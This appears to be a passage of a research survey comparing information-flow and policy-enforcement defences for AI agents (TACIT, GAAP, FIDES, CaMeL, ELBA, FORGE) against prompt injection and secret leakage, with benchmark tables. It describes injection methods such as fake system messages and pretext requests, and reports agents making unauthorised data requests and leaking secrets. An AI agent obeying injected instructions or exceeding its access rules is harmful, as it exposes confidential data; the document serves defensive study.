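With the policies on, AgentDojo scored 29 of the 2,940 runs as successful attacks because the agent had visited a certain web address. The researchers reviewed all 29 by hand, found no security violation, and counted them as resisted. This test is more informative than the standard one because its result doesn't depend on how well a model resists persuasion. Its conditions are also close to the assumption behind ELBA's theorem, that the model may write any program.

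### Tests that look for leaked secrets

AgentDojo mostly tests whether an attacker can make an agent act. Odersky and colleagues built their own test of whether secrets would reach the agent's output, using a software project with a folder of secret keys, a database and confidential documents. They ran each trial with the secrets in TACIT's `Classified` wrapper and again with them as ordinary text.

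The test has 12 legitimate tasks, some of which involve the secret files, such as summarising a confidential incident report. The researchers ran each task with each of ten injections, for 120 trials. Some injections were notes in code comments, while others imitated system messages, claimed that the secrets were synthetic test data, or supplied ready-to-run Scala code. In another 11 trials, the user was the attacker. The user asked for the secrets directly in five of these and used a pretext, such as an administrator's emergency, in the other six.

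| Model | Trials | No leak, wrapped | No leak, unwrapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with injections | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All 131 | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with injections | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | All 131 | 100% | 91.6% |

The totals for unwrapped secrets make the models look safer than they were. Sonnet leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax in 11. Ten of those 13 leaks came from malicious requests, which made up only a twelfth of the trials. With equal numbers of malicious and non-malicious requests, MiniMax would have scored about 62%.

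The perfect scores with wrapping are also limited evidence. If the 11 malicious requests were a random sample, a system that leaked on 24% of all such requests would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 11 (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). The argument that TACIT keeps secrets from a hostile model therefore rests on its type system, though the test adds some reassurance that the compiler and library have no obvious holes.

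Stanley and colleagues tested GAAP on 20 tasks of their own, with 48 tools, and ran seven attacks on each task. GAAP blocked every disclosure. Without protection, every attack succeeded on at least one task. Five attacks still succeeded when a second language model judged each tool call, and five succeeded against Conseca, a system in which an isolated model writes a policy for each request.

Many of these 140 combinations were easy because an attack can work only if the task includes the actions it depends on. For example, one attack requires a purchase with coupons, which only two of the 20 tasks involve. The more useful result is that both defences that relied on a model's judgement failed when the attack hid private data among tool calls that looked intended.

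### How many tasks the policies cost

FIDES's developers measured the cost of their policies by running the same tasks without attacks:

| GPT-4o agent | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

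The ordinary agent with checks has one label for the whole conversation, and on Slack the resulting overtainting prevented it from completing almost four-fifths of the tasks it could otherwise do. The checks reduced task completion much less for FIDES, which hides untrusted text in variables. But FIDES completed fewer tasks even without the checks, since GPT-4o often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls.

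A stronger model can fix mistakes of this kind. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1, a reasoning model, up from 41%. But no model can complete a task that the policy forbids, such as the many banking tasks that tell the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file.

Garby and colleagues themselves ran CaMeL on the banking tasks and found that its policy checks roughly halved its utility. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 runs without the checks and 18 with them. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 34 without them and 18 with them. Randori, whose checks are always on, completed 31 to 36 of 48 runs, depending on the model.

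Part of Randori's advantage comes from endorsement. Without it, Randori's score fell from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. The tasks it no longer completed required reading a file and acting on its contents.

ELBA also completed far fewer tasks with its policies on. On Slack without attacks, it completed 14–18 of 21 tasks with the policies off and 8–10 with them on. CaMeL, run with the same models, completed 13–17 without policies and 4–6 with them. Some of these differences could be due to chance because there are so few tasks. But with the policies on, ELBA also completed more tasks than CaMeL in the 105 attacked runs for every model and attack format. A likely reason is that ELBA can look at one result before writing the next program.

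On its developers' 20 tasks, GAAP completed two fewer than an unprotected agent. It did about as well as that agent on AgentDojo and 10% worse on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose tasks often take unexpected turns. For both benchmarks, Stanley and colleagues assumed that the user approved every disclosure. These results therefore measure the utility lost by planning in GAAP's language, but not the utility lost when a policy refuses a disclosure.

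GAAP's plans sometimes fail because the model writes instructions for later steps too early. In one shopping task, the model wrote a plan that ruled out repeating the checkout step. The shop then asked for a one-time code and a second checkout attempt, so the agent gave up. The clinic's agent could fail in the same way if it planned a report before finding out how the diagnosis column records diabetes.

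Utility scores can also reflect luck. One banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transactions' untrusted descriptions, which contained the evidence, so GPT-4o judged by the amounts alone, decided a large one looked suspicious, and changed the password. The agent had broken no rule, and AgentDojo counted the task as complete.

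### The cost of writing typed code

Models have seen far less Scala with capture checking than Python, so forcing an agent to write it might make the agent worse at its job. Odersky and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline and a shop. They compared ordinary tool calls with Scala programs and averaged ten runs of each task:

| Model | Airline, tool calls | Airline, Scala | Shop, tool calls | Shop, Scala |
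|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

Scala did slightly better every time, which Odersky and colleagues attribute to clearer return types and the compiler's error messages. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% with ordinary tools.

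These results are good evidence that current models can write the language. They are weaker evidence of how much utility agents lose when data is kept secret from them, because the functions for τ²-bench return customers' details as ordinary values. The clinic's agent, by contrast, would have to work with a table it cannot read.

Compiler errors caused little delay. Between 0.3% and 7.9% of the Scala programs in τ²-bench needed retries, usually one or two. ELBA's agents averaged 0.13 retries per run on AgentDojo, and 7 of 2,688 runs ended because the model could not produce a program that compiled.

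Extra calls to the model make these systems slower and more expensive to run. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL. GAAP took an average of 188 seconds per task on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, against 28 for the unprotected agent, and running both benchmarks cost $80.78 instead of $28.25. Much of the difference comes from plans with branches that never run. GAAP can also take up a lot of the user's time at first. One task needed 57 approvals when GAAP did not save the user's answers, and seven when it did.

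### PCAS and rules that depend on history

Besides keeping data secret and resisting injection, organisations want agents to follow their other rules, such as an airline's rules about who can cancel a booking. PCAS, short for Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems, takes an existing agent and a formal policy and adds a monitor that blocks any action the policy forbids. *Before the Tool Call* (2026), which presents a related system, reports that PCAS raised policy compliance from 48% to 93% across leading models, with no violations in the monitored runs. If no monitored run broke a rule, the remaining 7% presumably reflects something else, such as unfinished tasks.

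*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the system, renamed FORGE. It adds code at the points where an agent calls a model or a tool, and records every message, call and result in a graph. An arrow connects two events if the earlier one might have influenced the later one. FORGE assumes that a model's reply depends on everything in its history, the same cautious assumption that the join makes.

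Policies are written in Datalog, a language of logical rules that originated in database research. The clinic could write:

```
SawPatients(e) :- ToolResult(e, "read_table").
SawPatients(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), SawPatients(d).
Deny(a) :- EmailToPartner(a), SawPatients(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". Under the first two rules, an event is exposed to patient data if it is the result of reading the table or depends on another exposed event. The third rule denies any email to the partner that has an exposed event in its history. An agent that has called only an approved counting tool can still send the counts.

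Before each action, FORGE combines the policy with facts about the action, the user and the recorded history. A denial overrides any permission, and the agent receives an explanation so it can try something else. The guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the graph is accurate. A language model can translate a written policy into Datalog, but Palumbo and colleagues say that someone must check the translation before using it.

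Enforcing rules can improve an agent's work. On τ²-bench, FORGE raised the average success rate of three models from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on shop tasks. Nearly all the airline gain came from 33 combinations of model and task in which FORGE had blocked at least one action. The success rate for those combinations rose by 31 percentage points. This is probably because an agent that breaks the airline's rules is often doing the task wrong, and being blocked lets it correct itself. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on the airline tasks with FORGE.

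Palumbo and colleagues also compared two policies on AgentDojo while keeping the agent, the model (GPT-4o) and the monitor the same. They repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, a simple defence built into AgentDojo:

| Policy | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| FIDES's policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
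| Rules on each action and argument | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

FIDES's policy forbids important actions once the conversation contains untrusted text. Under the other policy, whether an action is allowed depends on whether the user requested it and whether its target came from an acceptable source. The agent completed almost twice as many tasks under this second policy, and attacks succeeded at a similar rate, so coarse policies may cause much of the utility loss in information-flow systems. The comparison does not test FIDES as a whole, because AgentDojo's ordinary agent does not hide untrusted text in variables as FIDES does.

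### Which results can be compared

The table below shows the AgentDojo results. "Off" and "on" indicate whether policy checks were enabled, and a range covers different settings or models. The scores for CaMeL's published results and for TACIT come from Odersky and colleagues.

| System | Models | Tasks | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | GPT-4o | All four settings | Off 50–65%, on 41–59% | On: 0 after correction |
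| CaMeL, published | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All four settings | 1–54% | 0 of 963 |
| TACIT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All four settings | 40–64% | 0 of 963 |
| CaMeL, published | o4-mini-high | All four settings | 63–81% | 1 of 963 |
| TACIT | o4-mini-high | All four settings | 48–69% | 1 of 963 |
| CaMeL, rerun by Garby and colleagues | GPT-5.2, MiMo-v2.5 | Bank | Off 67–71%, on 38% | On: 0 in completed runs |
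| Randori (LLMbda) | GPT-5.2, Qwen3.7-plus, MiMo-v2.5 | Bank | On 65–75% | 2 of 1,296 |
| CaMeL, rerun for *Language-Based Agent Control* | Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Sonnet 5, GPT 5.4 | Slack | Off 62–81%, on 19–29% | 0 of 1,260 |
| ELBA | Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Sonnet 5, GPT 5.4 | Slack | Off 67–86%, on 38–48% | 0 of 1,260 |
| FORGE, rules on each action | GPT-4o | All four settings | Off 84%, on 63% | On: 0.9% |

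The fairest comparisons are between neighbouring rows with the same models and tasks. With o4-mini-high, TACIT scored lower than CaMeL in all four settings, including by 29 percentage points on office tasks and 21 on Slack tasks, although Odersky and colleagues describe its utility as comparable to CaMeL's. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two were fairly close except on travel tasks, where CaMeL completed 1.4% and TACIT 64.3%. A gap that large suggests that CaMeL worked badly with that model on those tasks.

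The clinic can learn very little from comparing rows further apart. Randori's 75% on the banking tasks and FIDES's 52.5% come from different models and different rules about what an agent may do. Even CaMeL alone completed 69% of the Slack tasks in its published results with o4-mini-high, but no more than 29% in the rerun with newer models and checks on. A newer model does not always help a system whose prompts were written for an older one. Stanley and colleagues had to run CaMeL on GPT-5 because its utility fell sharply with GPT-5.6-Sol, the model they used for everything else.

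All these models predate the strongest ones of late 2026. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes with variables and typed code, so the utility figures may be too low for them. They may also resist the standard attacks without any added defence, which would make those attacks even less useful for comparing defences. Tasks that a policy forbids will remain impossible unless the policy changes.

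### Policies written by data owners

Almost all these tests measure whether a secret leaked or an injection worked. The clinic would also want to know whether an agent can produce useful reports while obeying the patients' rules on minors and group sizes, but none of the tests on agents includes such a rule. PrivGuard's tests used data-use policies, but on programs written by people.

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on MALADE, a group of agents that looks for links between drugs and health problems. An agent could read the US drug regulator's label data only on behalf of a user with the right role, and only after a supervisor had approved it in the same session. When these rules were only in the prompt, the agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 trials. When FORGE enforced them, the agents made none. They reached the correct answer in all 15 trials either way, though average time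 rose from 59 to 67 seconds with FORGE. However, the labels describe drugs rather than patients, and the rules control only who may read them, not what form the results must take.

ELBA's developers tested their rule that a bibliography may contain only DBLP entries. Across 100 bibliographies, an ordinary agent with web search got 19 of 1,002 citations wrong, while ELBA's agent got none of 925 wrong. The clinic's `Report` type would protect its counts in the same way.

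A test for the clinic could use invented patient tables and a few dozen requests from a research partner. Some requests would be allowed, some would ask for groups that are too small, and some would come in pairs that together reveal one patient's diagnosis. The clinic would check whether the agent sent correct counts when the policy allowed them. It would also run each program on a second table that has different diagnoses but produces the same permitted report, and check that the email to the partner stayed the same.
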